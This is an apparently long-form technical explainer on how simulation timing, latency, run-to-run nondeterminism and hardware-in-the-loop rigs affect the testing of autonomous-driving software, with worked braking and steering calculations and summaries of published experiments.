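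The timer also covers only the software's computation, on a server with desktop graphics cards. The end-to-end latency of a real car, from the capture of the sensor data to the moment the command takes effect, also includes delays from the camera, the data transfer and the brakes or steering. However, timing every decision captures the occasional slow ones. UniAD, whose computing time varies a lot, scored lower with measured times than with a constant delay at the same average rate. Measured times also make the test somewhat less repeatable, because they depend on what else the server is doing.

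Weng and Yun (2026), in a paper on a driving network that can switch between image resolutions, describe timing differently. Their software has a control period, the planned interval between decisions, and the interval it actually achieves is

loop period = max(control period, execution time)

With a control period of 50 milliseconds, software that needs 30 milliseconds makes a decision every 50 milliseconds, while software that needs 130 milliseconds makes one every 130 milliseconds. The formula does not round the time down. The researchers set the age of the command separately by holding the previous command for a chosen delay.

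This separation is useful because software can send commands frequently even when each one takes a long time to compute. A program that works on several images at once, like an assembly line, might send a command every 50 milliseconds although each one takes 100 milliseconds to compute. The formula from Ji and colleagues would make such a program skip a decision, whereas a protocol with separate settings can represent it correctly. Weng and Yun did not vary the two settings independently, since every delay they added was as long as the control period. They also kept the delay constant within each run and ran only 12 drives per configuration, so one failed drive changes the success rate by more than eight percentage points.

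How a test handles time also affects which designs look good. The driving model in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* (2026) has a slow part that reasons and a fast part that drives using the slow part's slightly outdated output. In plain lockstep, the fast part brings no benefit, because reasoning at every step takes no simulated time. The evaluation therefore included the model's measured delays on consumer hardware.

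### Why repeated runs still differ

Lockstep fixes the order in which the simulator and the driving software take turns, but not the order of the work inside each program, which can affect the arithmetic. For example, a computer that keeps four significant digits rounds 1000 + 0.4 to 1000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1000. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1000 + 0.8 rounds to 1001. Real computers keep far more digits, but their results can also depend on the order of addition.

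Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that rounding alone doesn't make simulation runs differ, because the same operations in the same order always give the same error. However, the order can change between runs. The operating system can run threads (strands of work within a program) in a different order each time, a graphics processor spreads calculations over many cores without a guaranteed order, and messages between parts of a simulator can arrive in a different order. Runs also vary when a physics engine adjusts its time step to the computer's speed, or when code reads the real clock instead of the simulated one.

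Chance and colleagues measured how far positions varied between repeated runs in CARLA, in lockstep with a fixed step of 0.05 seconds. They ran six short scenes at a T-junction 1,000 times each, with vehicles and pedestrians on fixed routes. The largest standard deviation was 3 centimetres in a scene where two vehicles passed without touching, and 59 centimetres in one where a car hit a pedestrian. The researchers kept all scenes within their limit of 1 centimetre by ignoring everything after a collision and holding processor load at or below 75 percent. Filling a server with simulations to run many drives at once can therefore make each one less repeatable.

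Rare deviations are also easy to miss. In a preliminary test, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by more than 10 centimetres. At that rate, a set of ten runs would include such a deviation only about 3 percent of the time.

CARLA has changed since then, but collisions can still make its results vary between runs. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) reports five runs of one CARLA test with the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. The runs produced two different driving scores, 53.7 and 32.2. They matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics engine produced different motion. Collisions therefore make the score unreliable, even though the car crashed in every run.

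The driving software can also cause variation between runs of the same test. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares two drivers over three runs of the same emergency-braking route. The rule-based driver repeated its speeds exactly, while the learned one drove differently each time.

### How often the verdict changes

Differences of a few centimetres between runs matter only if they change a test's result. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 CARLA scenarios ten times each with the same driving software and counted collisions, red lights run and other violations. The counts differed between runs in 40 scenarios (31 percent). At one four-way stop, the car got through safely in some runs, collided in others and sometimes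 blocked the junction together with another car. The researchers suspect that tiny differences in position led to different driving decisions.

In the least stable scenario, a software bug made the car drive straight through a street barrier in the same way every time, but CARLA counted anywhere from zero to five collisions. Some of the 31 percent therefore reflects faulty counting rather than different driving. Osikowicz and colleagues found no differences between runs in 200 scenarios in MetaDrive, a simpler simulator. They also used different driving software and easier scenarios there, so the improvement may not be due to the simulator alone, but the result shows that exact repetition is possible.

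In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) studied tests that pass in some runs and fail in others. They used five setups with 1,000 tests each, or 100 for Transfuser, which is slow, and ran each test ten times. The ranges in the table cover up to four requirements, such as staying in lane or keeping a distance from other cars.

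| Simulator and driving software | Minutes per run | Tests that both passed and failed |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, built-in driver | 1.5 | 4–16% |
| CARLA, Pylot (modular) | 5.6 | 0–6% |
| CARLA, Transfuser (end-to-end) | 12 | 0–40% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver | 2 | 22–74% |
| BeamNG, built-in driver on an empty single-lane road | 1 | 1% |

The last two rows use the same built-in BeamNG driver, so much of the instability comes from the scenario, especially from other traffic. The researchers watched videos of 40 unstable tests from the CARLA setups. Only one showed something physically impossible, a street vanishing under the car. The others showed unsteady control or ordinary differences between drives. The researchers advise against discarding such tests, because the failures may be real.

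Running each test only once can miss most of these failures. With CARLA's built-in driver, a random search that ran every test ten times found 888 violations of the required distance from static objects, compared with 122 when it ran every test once. If two versions of driving software are compared using single runs, any difference between them may therefore be due to chance.

Repeating every test takes a lot of computing time. The 10,000 Pylot runs alone add up to about 39 days on one machine. Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking at least 30 scenarios ten times each before the main experiment, which takes about 25 hours at five minutes per run. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers that predict from one run whether a test is unstable, so that engineers can repeat only the suspicious tests. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes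 running each test in two simulators and trusting the results on which they agree. This should filter out the quirks of one simulator, but not errors that both share.

Some research groups average scores over repeated runs. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) averages every published score over 27 evaluations, with each version of the software trained three times and each result tested nine times. Averaging makes the ranking of two programs more trustworthy, but it can hide a rare crash that engineers would want to investigate.

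### Moving openpilot into AlpaSim

Most of the programs in these experiments exist only for research, but *Lao Siji*, the competition entry mentioned earlier, started from openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance system that people already use on the road. Openpilot keeps the car in its lane and follows the vehicle ahead while a human supervises.

AlpaSim is designed for software that follows a given route, but openpilot has no input for one, so the researchers added a small network that feeds the route, the car's speed and acceleration, and its recent positions into the existing model. They also resampled AlpaSim's camera images to imitate the cameras and frame timing openpilot was trained on.

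Every 0.1 seconds, an extra program layer turns openpilot's plan into a path and speed for AlpaSim's controller, limiting the speed according to the curve and the vehicle ahead. The controller is designed to reach each planned position and has no penalty for steering, so if the plan requires harder braking than the brakes can deliver, it may steer instead and spin the car. The car spun this way in 32 of 433 test scenes when the researchers sent the controller their final model's unprocessed plan, and in none with the full layer.

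A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 metres from its route corridor. Otherwise the score depends on how far the car gets, up to a maximum of 1. The shipped openpilot model, connected through the extra layer, averaged 0.377 and scored zero in 247 of the 433 scenes. Without the layer it averaged 0.245. These scores don't measure how well openpilot drives on real roads, because it was never meant to turn at junctions and had not been trained on reconstructed images. Four research programs that had never trained in AlpaSim also scored zero in at least half of the scenes.

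Additional training on human driving records raised the score to 0.766, and training on situations that the software had reached in the simulator raised it to 0.907. The researchers changed only 5 percent of the model's parameters, and the whole process took about 34 hours on one graphics card. They repeated the final training with three random seeds, which gave scores between 0.902 and 0.912. They treat differences below 0.020 as inconclusive.

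The gain came almost entirely from steering. Between the two stages of training, the number of scenes in which the car left the road or its route fell from 56 to 16, while the front collisions it caused stayed at about 15. Without the speed limit for the vehicle ahead, these collisions rose to 76. Safe braking therefore still depended on openpilot's original estimate of the car in front and on a hand-written rule. AlpaSim's replayed traffic is also a weak test of braking and yielding.

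The adapted software needed a median of 42 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card, well within the 100 milliseconds between decisions, so stopping the simulation clock hides little in a typical cycle on that card. A slower computer in a car could exceed the 100 milliseconds without changing a lockstep score.

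## How much delay a driving loop can bear

A delay that is harmless on one road can cause a crash on another. How much delay a car can bear depends on what it has to do, and its two basic tasks, stopping for an obstacle and staying in a lane, have different limits.

### Braking

During the end-to-end latency *τ*, from image capture to braking, a car at speed *v* travels *v* × *τ* metres without reacting. It then brakes at a rate *a* and needs another *v*²/(2*a*) metres to stop:

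distance needed = *v* × *τ* + *v*² / (2*a*)

In the earlier example, the car travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 6 m/s², and a lorry is standing 40 metres ahead. Braking alone takes 33.3 metres. The car covers the other 6.7 metres in 0.33 seconds, so everything that happens before the brakes act has to fit into that time.

With a latency of 0.5 seconds, the car begins to brake 30 metres from the lorry and hits it at √(20² − 2 × 6 × 30) ≈ 6.3 m/s, or 23 km/h. Even small overruns matter, because a braking car is still moving fairly fast in its last metre. Exceeding the latency budget by 10 milliseconds leads to an impact at about 1.5 m/s, and exceeding it by 67 milliseconds leads to one at 4 m/s. A test that only counts collisions does not distinguish between these three impacts.

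The delay budget depends heavily on speed, road grip and detection distance. At 15 m/s, the same 40-metre gap leaves 1.4 seconds. On a wet road that allows braking at only 4 m/s², a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 50 metres to stop, which is longer than the gap, so no computer would be fast enough. If the perception software detects the lorry at 60 metres instead of 40, the budget at 20 m/s grows by one second, far more than a faster processor could save.

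### Steering

In lane keeping, late corrections can make the car weave. In the earlier lane example, the car travelled at 25 m/s and its software set the heading to 0.0087 − *k* × *y*, where *y* was the distance from the lane centre. The constant 0.0087 only shifts where the car settles, so it can be left out here. The car then moves sideways towards the centre at 25 × *k* × *y*, and with a delay of *τ* seconds, it uses the value of *y* from *τ* seconds ago.

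When a car weaves slowly from side to side, the steering has time to produce a correction larger than the deviation. The correction shrinks as the weaving gets faster, until it is too small to matter. The crossover frequency is the weaving frequency at which the correction is as large as the deviation. In this example it is 25 × *k* radians per second, where one full weave is 2π radians.

Every correction also lags behind the deviation that caused it. If the lag reaches half a weave, the steering pushes the car outwards when it should pull it back. The phase margin is the amount of further lag that the loop can take at the crossover frequency before this happens. Here the car needs a quarter of a weave to turn a change of heading into a change of position, which leaves another quarter, or about 1.57 radians. A delay of *τ* adds a lag of *τ* times the frequency, so the loop stays stable as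 long as

*τ* < phase margin / crossover frequency

With *k* = 0.02, the crossover frequency is 0.5 radians per second and the car can tolerate a delay of 3.1 seconds. With *k* = 0.2, the limit drops to 0.31 seconds, but the car settles 4 centimetres from the lane centre instead of 44. A limit on steering latency therefore applies only to a particular controller and its settings.

A real car tolerates less delay because its steering does not respond instantly. A steering system with a time constant of 0.05 seconds, like that of the virtual car in *DynLimit*, uses up about 14 of the 90 degrees of phase margin and lowers the limit from 0.31 to 0.27 seconds. At the limit the car never stops weaving, and the ride gets worse at much shorter delays. With *k* = 0.2, the car begins to overshoot the lane centre once the delay passes about 0.07 seconds.

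Holding a command adds to the delay. If the software issues a command every *T* seconds, the car keeps each one until the next arrives. At any moment the current command has been in force for *T*/2 seconds on average, so the loop behaves roughly as if its delay were *T*/2 longer. A program that needs 100 milliseconds per decision, and starts the next one only when it has finished, therefore steers with an effective delay of about 150 milliseconds.

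For such a program, the rule gives a limit of 0.21 seconds per decision in the example with *k* = 0.2, and an exact calculation gives 0.20. The rule overestimates the limit when the car holds each command for a long time. If computing took no time, the rule would give a maximum hold of 0.63 seconds, but the car becomes unstable beyond 0.4 seconds.

### Dividing the budget

The driving software gets only a part of the 0.33 seconds in the braking example. The table shows one possible division, with assumed values.

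| Part | Time |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next camera frame, at 10 frames a second (worst case) | 100 ms |
| Exposure, readout and conversion of the image | 30 ms |
| Driving software | 90 ms |
| Command on the car's data network | 10 ms |
| Build-up of brake pressure | 100 ms |

The delay in the first row occurs before the camera captures the image, so it is not part of the end-to-end latency, but the car keeps moving during it. This delay depends on the update rate, and a camera that takes 30 frames a second would cut it to 33 milliseconds, saving three quarters as much time as removing the driving software altogether. Without the faster camera, if the perception software has to see an object in two frames before reporting it, the delay grows by another 100 milliseconds and the car no longer stops in time.

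Published latencies usually cover only the third row. *SWIFT* reports 110 milliseconds per decision on Bench2Drive, counted from the moment the current images move to the graphics processor until the planned path returns to the main processor. The model in *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* computes for 32 milliseconds, but a complete step in the test takes 58 because the program also prepares the sensor data and runs the evaluation code.

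*Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for choosing a public driving model for a given vehicle. The procedure rules out models whose computing time exceeds the deadline, but it does not assume the rest are fast enough, because image handling and data transfer add further delay. Two candidates that computed within the deadline missed it on a real van for this reason.

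Update rate and latency can also be tested separately. *Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* ran the same trained model on 32 CARLA routes, once with a new command every 50 milliseconds and once with a new command every 100 milliseconds, each repeated for one step. CARLA waited for each decision, so only the update rate differed. At the higher rate the car completed 94 percent of its routes, compared with 82 percent at the lower rate. It also left its route 4.3 times per kilometre instead of 11.3 and ran 6.9 red lights per kilometre instead of 10.4.

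The driving score stayed about level, at 32.9 against 34.0, partly because a car that gets further has more chances to break a rule. By the half-period rule, the two versions differ by only 25 milliseconds of average delay, a small difference to explain such a gap in completion. The researchers also ran the slower version only once.

### The 100-millisecond target

Developers often aim to finish each decision within 100 milliseconds, the time between frames at 10 frames a second. The camera streams in *FaultGene* and the AlpaSim competition track run at this rate. Software that finishes one frame before the next arrives never builds up a queue. This is an argument about scheduling, and for cameras that take 20 frames a second the same reasoning would give a limit of 50 milliseconds.

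*SWIFT* makes it a design condition that a decision should take no longer than the interval between decisions, which is 100 milliseconds on Bench2Drive. Its model takes about 10 milliseconds too long. The paper also presents a latency of about 100 milliseconds as a requirement for closed-loop driving, based on its own experiment, in which the researchers delayed the model's commands by 100, 500 and 1,000 milliseconds. They tested no delays between 100 and 500 milliseconds, so the scores would equally fit a threshold of 150 or 300 milliseconds.

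Nothing in the braking or steering equations makes 100 milliseconds a special threshold. At 20 m/s, a 100-millisecond delay adds 2 metres to the stopping distance, which matters if the car has 1 metre to spare but not if it has 20.

### What late commands do to driving scores

Four groups have measured the effect of delay in closed-loop simulation. The table lists their main results, except those of Huang and colleagues, who counted collisions. The scores in the first four rows come from Bench2Drive and those in the last row come from HUGSIM, so the last row cannot be compared with the others.

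| Driving software | Timing of the delayed test | Score without delay | Score with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| *SWIFT* | Commands 100, 500 or 1,000 ms late | 80.3 | 75.6, 50.2, 11.3 |
| UniAD | One decision per second | 40.2 (30 per second) | 32.9 |
| VAD | Measured computing time, about 105 ms | 42.4 | 31.9 |
| TCP | Measured computing time, at most 50 ms | Almost the same | 42.6 |
| *DriveWLA*, 5 refinement steps | Free-running, cycle of 1.61 s | 38.4 | 26.3 |

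The *SWIFT* experiment used the most drives per score, with three runs of the 220 Bench2Drive routes at each delay. The model successfully completed 372 of 660 drives without delay, 344 at 100 milliseconds, 110 at 500 and 6 at 1,000. Scores differed by at most about 3 points between the three repetitions, so chance cannot explain the drop.

Ji and colleagues ran UniAD on the same routes at 14 fixed decision rates. Its score rose from 32.9 at one decision per second to 39.5 at 20 and 40.6 at 24, then levelled off. The rise was uneven, with 35.6 at three decisions per second and 33.7 at five, so a difference of two points between neighbouring rates means little. The car also corrected itself more often at higher rates, which reduced the share of smooth driving from 42 percent at one decision per second to 28 percent at 20.

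With its real computing times, UniAD made 2.3 decisions per second on average and scored 30.7, lower than at any of the fixed rates, including one per second. VAD scored a quarter below the result published with the benchmark. Ji and colleagues suggest that VAD was sensitive to delay because it drove much faster than the surrounding traffic.

TCP's performance barely dropped, but the test was unlikely to detect a drop. The method treats any decision made in under 100 milliseconds as instant, and TCP ran at the simulator's full rate of 20 decisions per second. It also drove at about 60 percent of the speed of the cars around it, so it traveled less far during each millisecond of delay.

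The *DriveWLA* version in the table refines a planned path in 5 steps, and the one described earlier uses 10. Both lost about 12 points in free-running mode. The 10-step version took 0.12 seconds longer per cycle but still scored higher in both modes, so its better paths more than made up for the added delay. It lost more on scenes the benchmark labels hard, where its score dropped from 31.4 to 14.5, than on those labeled easy, where it dropped from 73.9 to 60.0. Its collision mark improved from 65.8 to 73.3, probably because the delayed car got less far along its routes and met less traffic.

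Huang and colleagues gave the driving model SimLingo 500 milliseconds per decision, although it needs 598 on their workstation. Whenever a plan was late, the car kept following its last command. It covered about half of the route length and collided on 80 to 90 percent of the routes in each of three towns. In a related test without the deadline, it had no collisions. Each town had only five routes, each repeated two or three times, but the effect is too large for the small sample to matter much.

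The model ORION needs 1,020 milliseconds, so it missed the same deadline on every call and never left the starting point. Judged by collisions alone, it would have looked like the safest model in the test.

### Why UniAD loses little and SWIFT collapses

At one decision per second, UniAD keeps about 81 percent of its best score, while *SWIFT* keeps 14 percent of its undelayed score at a delay of one second. Part of the difference may come from how each test applies a late command.

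In the *SWIFT* test, each decision uses the images captured when it begins, and the previous command stays in force until the delay has passed. The new command then takes effect and the next decision begins. With a one-second delay, the car therefore always acts on images that are between one and two seconds old. At 20 m/s, it has travelled an average of 30 metres since those images were taken. The test increases latency and lowers the update rate together, so it cannot show which of the two makes the driving worse.

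Ji and colleagues describe their test less clearly. The software skips decisions, and the car will "retain the previous control action" in the meantime. This most naturally means that the new command waits, as in the other test, but it could also mean that the simulator applies each new command at once and holds it until the next decision. In that case the images would be between zero and one second old, averaging 0.5 seconds instead of 1.5.

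This can't be the whole explanation, since *SWIFT* had already lost 37 percent of its score at a delay of 500 milliseconds, when its images were 0.75 seconds old on average. The starting scores also differ. The driving score multiplies route completion by a penalty for each violation, and UniAD reaches only about 40 points even when it decides quickly. Many of its drives go wrong without long delays, so longer delays have fewer good drives to affect.

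UniAD also gains less from fast decisions than a better model would. Ji and colleagues found accidents in which it had planned a correct path, then replaced it with a wrong one when another vehicle approached quickly. Deciding more often gives such a model more opportunities to make this mistake.

Testing both models under the same rule for late commands would show how much each explanation contributes. Until someone does this, the flat UniAD curve is weak evidence that a car can drive on one decision per second.

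### The slowest decisions

UniAD's result at its real computing times shows why an average is a poor measure of latency. It made 2.3 decisions per second on average, but scored lower than it did at a steady rate of one. Ji and colleagues traced the slow frames to a part of the planner that moves the path away from a possible collision. This part runs only when another part of the network predicts that something may block the way, and it takes more than 150 milliseconds, so UniAD is slowest when there is an obstacle ahead. When the researchers removed the part that makes this prediction, the driving score rose by 17 percent, to about 36.

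Suppose a program normally needs 80 milliseconds to make a decision, but needs 400 for one decision in a hundred. Its average is 83 milliseconds, barely above normal. At 20 m/s, however, the car travels 6.4 metres farther during a slow decision than during a normal one. That uses up nearly all of the 6.7-metre reserve in the braking example, and the 99 quick decisions do not make up for the extra distance. If slow decisions occur at random, about one emergency in a hundred coincides with one, but if obstacles cause them, as in UniAD, almost every emergency does.

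A single slow decision matters less in steering, because the next few commands can correct the error. Racing leaves less margin for this. Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, argue that a race car's stability often depends on its worst latency, because the car drives close to the limit of its tyres' grip. They base this on reasoning and earlier work, not on their own measurements. They recommend that researchers publish the whole distribution of latencies and a curve showing how performance changes with added delay.

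Engineers commonly state tail latency as a percentile, but how often slow decisions occur also depends on the update rate. Huang and colleagues judge models by the 95th percentile of end-to-end latency, so one decision in 20 may take longer. At 10 decisions a second, that is one slow decision every two seconds. The 99th percentile still allows one every 10 seconds, and the 99.99th allows one about every 17 minutes.

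Finding rare delays takes many measurements. *SWIFT* reports the timing of 200 decisions, which took 109.9 milliseconds on average with a standard deviation of 2.9. This shows that the model's timing is steady in ordinary operation, but a sample of 200 would most likely miss a delay that occurs once in a thousand decisions.

### Held commands and tracked plans

The car's behavior while it waits for a decision matters as much as the length of the wait. The car can hold the last steering angle and pedal position, or follow the last planned path with a fast controller that uses the car's current position.

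Suppose a car reaches a bend with a radius of 200 metres at 20 m/s, and its next decision is late. If it keeps steering straight, it drifts away from the lane's course with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², and after one second it is a metre too far out. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres of room on each side, so it has crossed the line. But the camera could see the bend a second earlier, so the plan made then includes it, and a controller that follows this plan turns the wheel at the right place.

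According to Huang and colleagues, holding a command generally lets errors build up because it ignores all newer measurements of the car's own motion. If the car instead follows a plan using fresh measurements, the loss is at most proportional to how far the ideal plan has changed during the delay. That limit holds only if the controller steadily reduces deviations from the path.

Tracking a plan takes the slow network out of the steering loop. The delay that matters for stability is then that of the position measurement and the controller, which may be a few hundredths of a second. Tracking does not help the car brake sooner for a new obstacle. If a pedestrian steps out after the camera took its image, the old plan does not include them, and the car reacts only when the next plan arrives.

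In a simulator test, Huang and colleagues froze the camera images at random for up to one or three seconds while the models went on planning with current speed and position. Collision rates stayed close to normal, whereas SimLingo collided on most routes when its commands were held. The comparison is uneven because the images froze only now and then, while SimLingo faced its deadline throughout. Converting an existing model to plan in the background also proved difficult. The researchers tried three add-on programs for this. Two failed before completing a route, and the third covered 7 percent of the route length and collided every time.

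The two methods performed almost equally on a real van, which used the same plans under both controllers and drove at no more than 1.5 m/s. The safety driver took over three times in 6.1 minutes with plan tracking and four times in 7.4 minutes with held commands. Typically 2.3 seconds had passed since the camera took the image. At that speed the van moves only 3.4 metres in that time, so plan tracking had little to correct.

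In another test, the same van tracked plans from a quicker model at up to 4 m/s. It completed all three trips with one second of added delay, but neither of the two trips with two seconds.

The acceptable delay also depends on whether the car holds commands or tracks a plan. If it holds commands, Huang and colleagues require a model to produce its output within one control period, which is 10 milliseconds on their van. No camera-based model in their collection comes close to that. If it tracks a plan, they allow 1.2 seconds, but they recommend checking this limit in closed loop for each vehicle.

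The *DriveWLA* and *SWIFT* results are consistent with this. In free-running mode, *DriveWLA* outputs a four-second path, and it lost about 30 percent of its score with a 1.7-second cycle. The *SWIFT* test held the pedals and steering wheel in place, and the model lost 86 percent of its score at a one-second delay. The models and benchmarks differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

### Thinking slowly and acting fast

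Some developers split the model into two networks. A large one interprets the scene at a low rate, and a small one plans a path many times between those interpretations, using the latest interpretation and the current camera images.

In *SWIFT*, a large network with two billion parameters runs once a second on its own graphics processor, and a small network with 300 million parameters runs ten times a second on another. Each update of the large network takes 942 milliseconds on Bench2Drive. Its interpretation is therefore about a second old when the small network first uses it, and the small network keeps using it for almost another second. *SWIFT* trains the large network to anticipate the next two seconds, just enough to cover the computing time plus the interval between updates. If an update took longer than a second, updates would pile up.

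The small network relies heavily on the current images. When the researchers hid them and left it with only the older interpretation, the score fell by 10.8 points and success on the emergency-braking routes fell from 88 to 62 percent. The system therefore reacts faster to a sudden event only to the extent that the small network can recognise the event by itself. The system's main score of 80.3 comes from a test in which CARLA waited for each of the small network's decisions. Since that network takes about 110 milliseconds, the 75.6 points scored at a delay of 100 milliseconds are the fairer figure. Both networks ran on data-centre processors, and the researchers have not yet tried the system in a car.

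*Think at 5 Hz, Act at 20 Hz* uses a similar principle with a seven-billion-parameter language model, which takes in a new frame every 0.2 seconds. A small network reads the stored result every 50 milliseconds. During training, the researchers randomly varied the age of this result so that the small network learned to cope with outdated information. This lowered the error of its planned points from 3.7 to 3.1 centimetres on recorded drives.

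With more frequent commands, the car completed 94 percent of its routes in closed-loop tests, compared with 37 percent for the original system, which repeats every other command. It also hit other vehicles 11.2 times per kilometre, up from 3.2. The researchers attribute the extra collisions to the car now reaching traffic that it has not learned to handle.

In *AutoMoT*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that their model needs 117 milliseconds per decision when it interprets the scene anew and 37 when it reuses an earlier interpretation. With an interpretation one second old, the average error of the planned path rose only from 32.2 to 32.4 centimetres. However, they measured this on recorded drives, where the car's position never depends on the plan, so a small error cannot grow from one decision to the next. The test therefore does not show how the car would drive in a closed loop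 with an interpretation that old.

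## How a hardware-in-the-loop rig works

On a HIL rig, the driving computer must receive data through all its camera, radar and network connectors at the rate a real car would deliver it. Engineers therefore split the simulator across several machines that run at different speeds.

### The parts of a rig

Seiger and Sievers, of the test-equipment maker dSPACE, describe a rig for a front camera. Its vehicle model runs on a real-time computer, which starts each calculation at a fixed time and must finish before the next is due. The computer updates the car and the surrounding traffic every millisecond. Brake pressure and tyre forces change quickly, so a detailed vehicle model needs much shorter steps than the 50 milliseconds common in SIL tests. At 20 m/s the virtual car moves 2 centimetres per step, and at 30 frames a second the computer takes about 33 steps between pictures.

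In a car, the driving computer exchanges messages with many other control units, such as those for the brakes, steering and airbags. The bench doesn't have these units, so the rig sends their messages instead, a technique called restbus simulation. If the computer received no wheel speeds, for example, it would normally report a fault and not drive. Many messages also carry a counter and a check value, and the rig has to get both right.

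Cardozo and Hlavác (2025), in *CARLA Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation Environment for Autonomous Driving*, describe a rig that combines CARLA with a CAN interface to test a driver-assistance front camera. They report that the interface made the scenarios and results much more realistic, and that the results were comparable to a real sensor's performance. They tested one camera setup, so the findings may not apply to a car with many sensors.

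The rendering computer receives the positions of the car and the other road users and computes what each sensor would record. Real-time tests with many sensors usually need several graphics processors, according to the simulation software maker IPG Automotive. The number depends on the camera pixels, the lidar points and the radar's field of view. Eight 8.3-megapixel cameras running at 30 frames a second would need about 2 billion pixels a second, some 70 times the load of the three 720p streams in *FaultGene*. Radar waves can also bounce off a guard rail and make the sensor detect an object that does not exist. To reproduce these false echoes, the simulator has to trace the paths of many rays.

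An interface unit then takes the place of the camera's lens and image chip. In the dSPACE rig, the graphics card sends its data through its monitor output. The interface unit converts this data into the camera's own signal, which can reach the driving computer through the types of camera cable listed in Fierce Electronics' *How to simulate automated vehicle ECUs in the lab*. The unit's timing is very predictable because it uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for one task.

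The interface unit also has to respond to the driving computer. When a real car enters a tunnel, the computer sends the image chip an instruction to collect light for longer. The unit has to accept the same instruction and brighten the next pictures, or the software's exposure control will not work. Sensor makers have not agreed on a standard for raw data, so engineers have to adapt the unit to each type of camera, radar or lidar.

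The driving computer sends its steering and braking commands back over the data network, and the real-time computer uses them in its next step. The vehicle model has to imitate the delays of the brakes and steering, though some rigs include real parts. Kim, Park and Han (2026), in *Safety-Aware Bayesian Inference of Personalized Lane Keeping Controllers*, tested a lane-keeping program with a physical steering wheel in the loop. The program, tuned to the habits of two drivers, drove much as it had in pure simulation.

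### One clock for all machines

All these machines must keep the same time. If the camera picture is 20 milliseconds older than the radar data and a car approaches at a relative speed of 40 m/s, the positions from the two sensors will differ by 0.8 metres. The software that combines the sensor data might then report two cars or treat one sensor as unreliable, even though the rig caused the error.

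A brief slowdown in one machine can make two runs of the same test differ. *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026) describes a system that links a real car to the CARLA simulator. When the simulation slows down, messages from the car arrive at a different point in simulated time. The developers plan to run all components on one clock and to separate a time-critical program from the rendering.

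On the road, however, events can happen at any time between camera frames. *From Code to Road* (2026) describes a test of a central computer that does the work of many control units, in which the camera runs at 5 frames a second and is deliberately out of step with the simulator. As with the video chunks described earlier, how long a pedestrian stays unseen depends on when they step out, and here it can be almost 200 milliseconds. A synchronised rig repeats the same delay in every run, so engineers have to shift the event between runs to find the longest delay.

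### Timing a parking computer

In *A Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation Scheme for Automatic Parking Assist* (2025), Liu, Yang and colleagues describe a rig for automatic parking built around a chip from their own company, Siengine. A server runs CARLA and draws the views from four 1920 × 1080 cameras around the car. A plug-in card sends these images over automotive camera cables to the chip's board, and the chip stitches them into one view from above. Neural networks on the chip find free parking spaces and other cars, and a separate processor for safety-critical work plans the path. A second chip turns the path into steering, throttle and brake commands and sends them back to the server in three CAN messages.

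To measure the delay, the server writes the time into the first eight pixels of each picture. The programs pass this time stamp along, and it returns to the server with the commands. The server subtracts it from the current time to get the round-trip time, 83 milliseconds. Both times come from the server's clock, so the result does not depend on the other clocks.

The programs on the two chips take 53 of the round trip's 83 milliseconds. The other 30 pass outside these programs, for example while data travels between the machines. Measuring each module's share requires synchronized clocks. An internet time service would leave the server's clock wrong by tens of milliseconds, which is too much for intervals this short. The rig therefore synchronizes the server's clock with the second chip's over a local network, which keeps it accurate to within microseconds.

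The measurement starts when the server sends the sensor data and ends when the commands return, so it leaves out the time spent rendering the images and moving the brakes and wheels. At the rig's top speed of 1.5 m/s, the car covers 12 centimetres in 83 milliseconds. All 30 parking attempts succeeded, with an average position error of 2 centimetres.

Some features of the rig make the task easier. CARLA supplies the car's exact position, which a real car has to estimate. The spaces are 3.2 metres wide and the car is 1.97 metres wide. The simulated cameras supply finished colour images without the strong distortion of fisheye lenses, so the test provides little evidence of how the system would handle raw images from a production car's cameras.

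### Why the simulator cannot wait

At 30 frames a second, a new camera frame is due every 33 milliseconds. In a lockstep SIL test, a frame that takes 60 milliseconds to draw only makes the test run longer. On a rig, the driving computer's clock keeps running while the frame is drawn, and its monitoring programs may treat the gap as a camera failure. The simulator therefore has to meet every deadline. An hour contains 108,000 frames, so a simulator that is on time for 99.9 percent of them is still late 108 times.

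The machines can overlap their work to keep up. If drawing a picture takes 25 milliseconds and sending it takes 20, the total of 45 milliseconds exceeds the 33 available per frame at 30 frames a second. But the graphics card can draw the next picture while the interface unit sends the previous one, so each stage only has to finish within 33 milliseconds on its own. Each picture is still 45 milliseconds old when it has fully arrived.

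Every way a rig can handle a missed deadline has side effects. If it sends the previous picture again, a lorry appears at the same distance in two successive frames. At 20 m/s the car has moved 0.67 metres in between, so software that calculates speed from changes in distance finds that the lorry has stopped approaching. One frame later, the lorry seems to approach at twice the true speed. If the rig sends nothing, the software can at least detect the gap. *FaultGene*, which delays sensor data on purpose, treats data as a lost frame if it arrives later than the perception software tolerates.

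*CommonRoad-Game* (2026), a simulator in which a person drives among automated cars, schedules a start time for every cycle. When the simulation falls too far behind, it stops drawing frames until it catches up, and it moves the person's car according to the real time elapsed. A person may hardly notice a few missing frames, but skipping them in a test of a driving computer would leave gaps in the camera stream.

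The rig has to record each missed deadline. Otherwise engineers cannot tell whether the car braked late because the driving computer was slow or because the simulator was.

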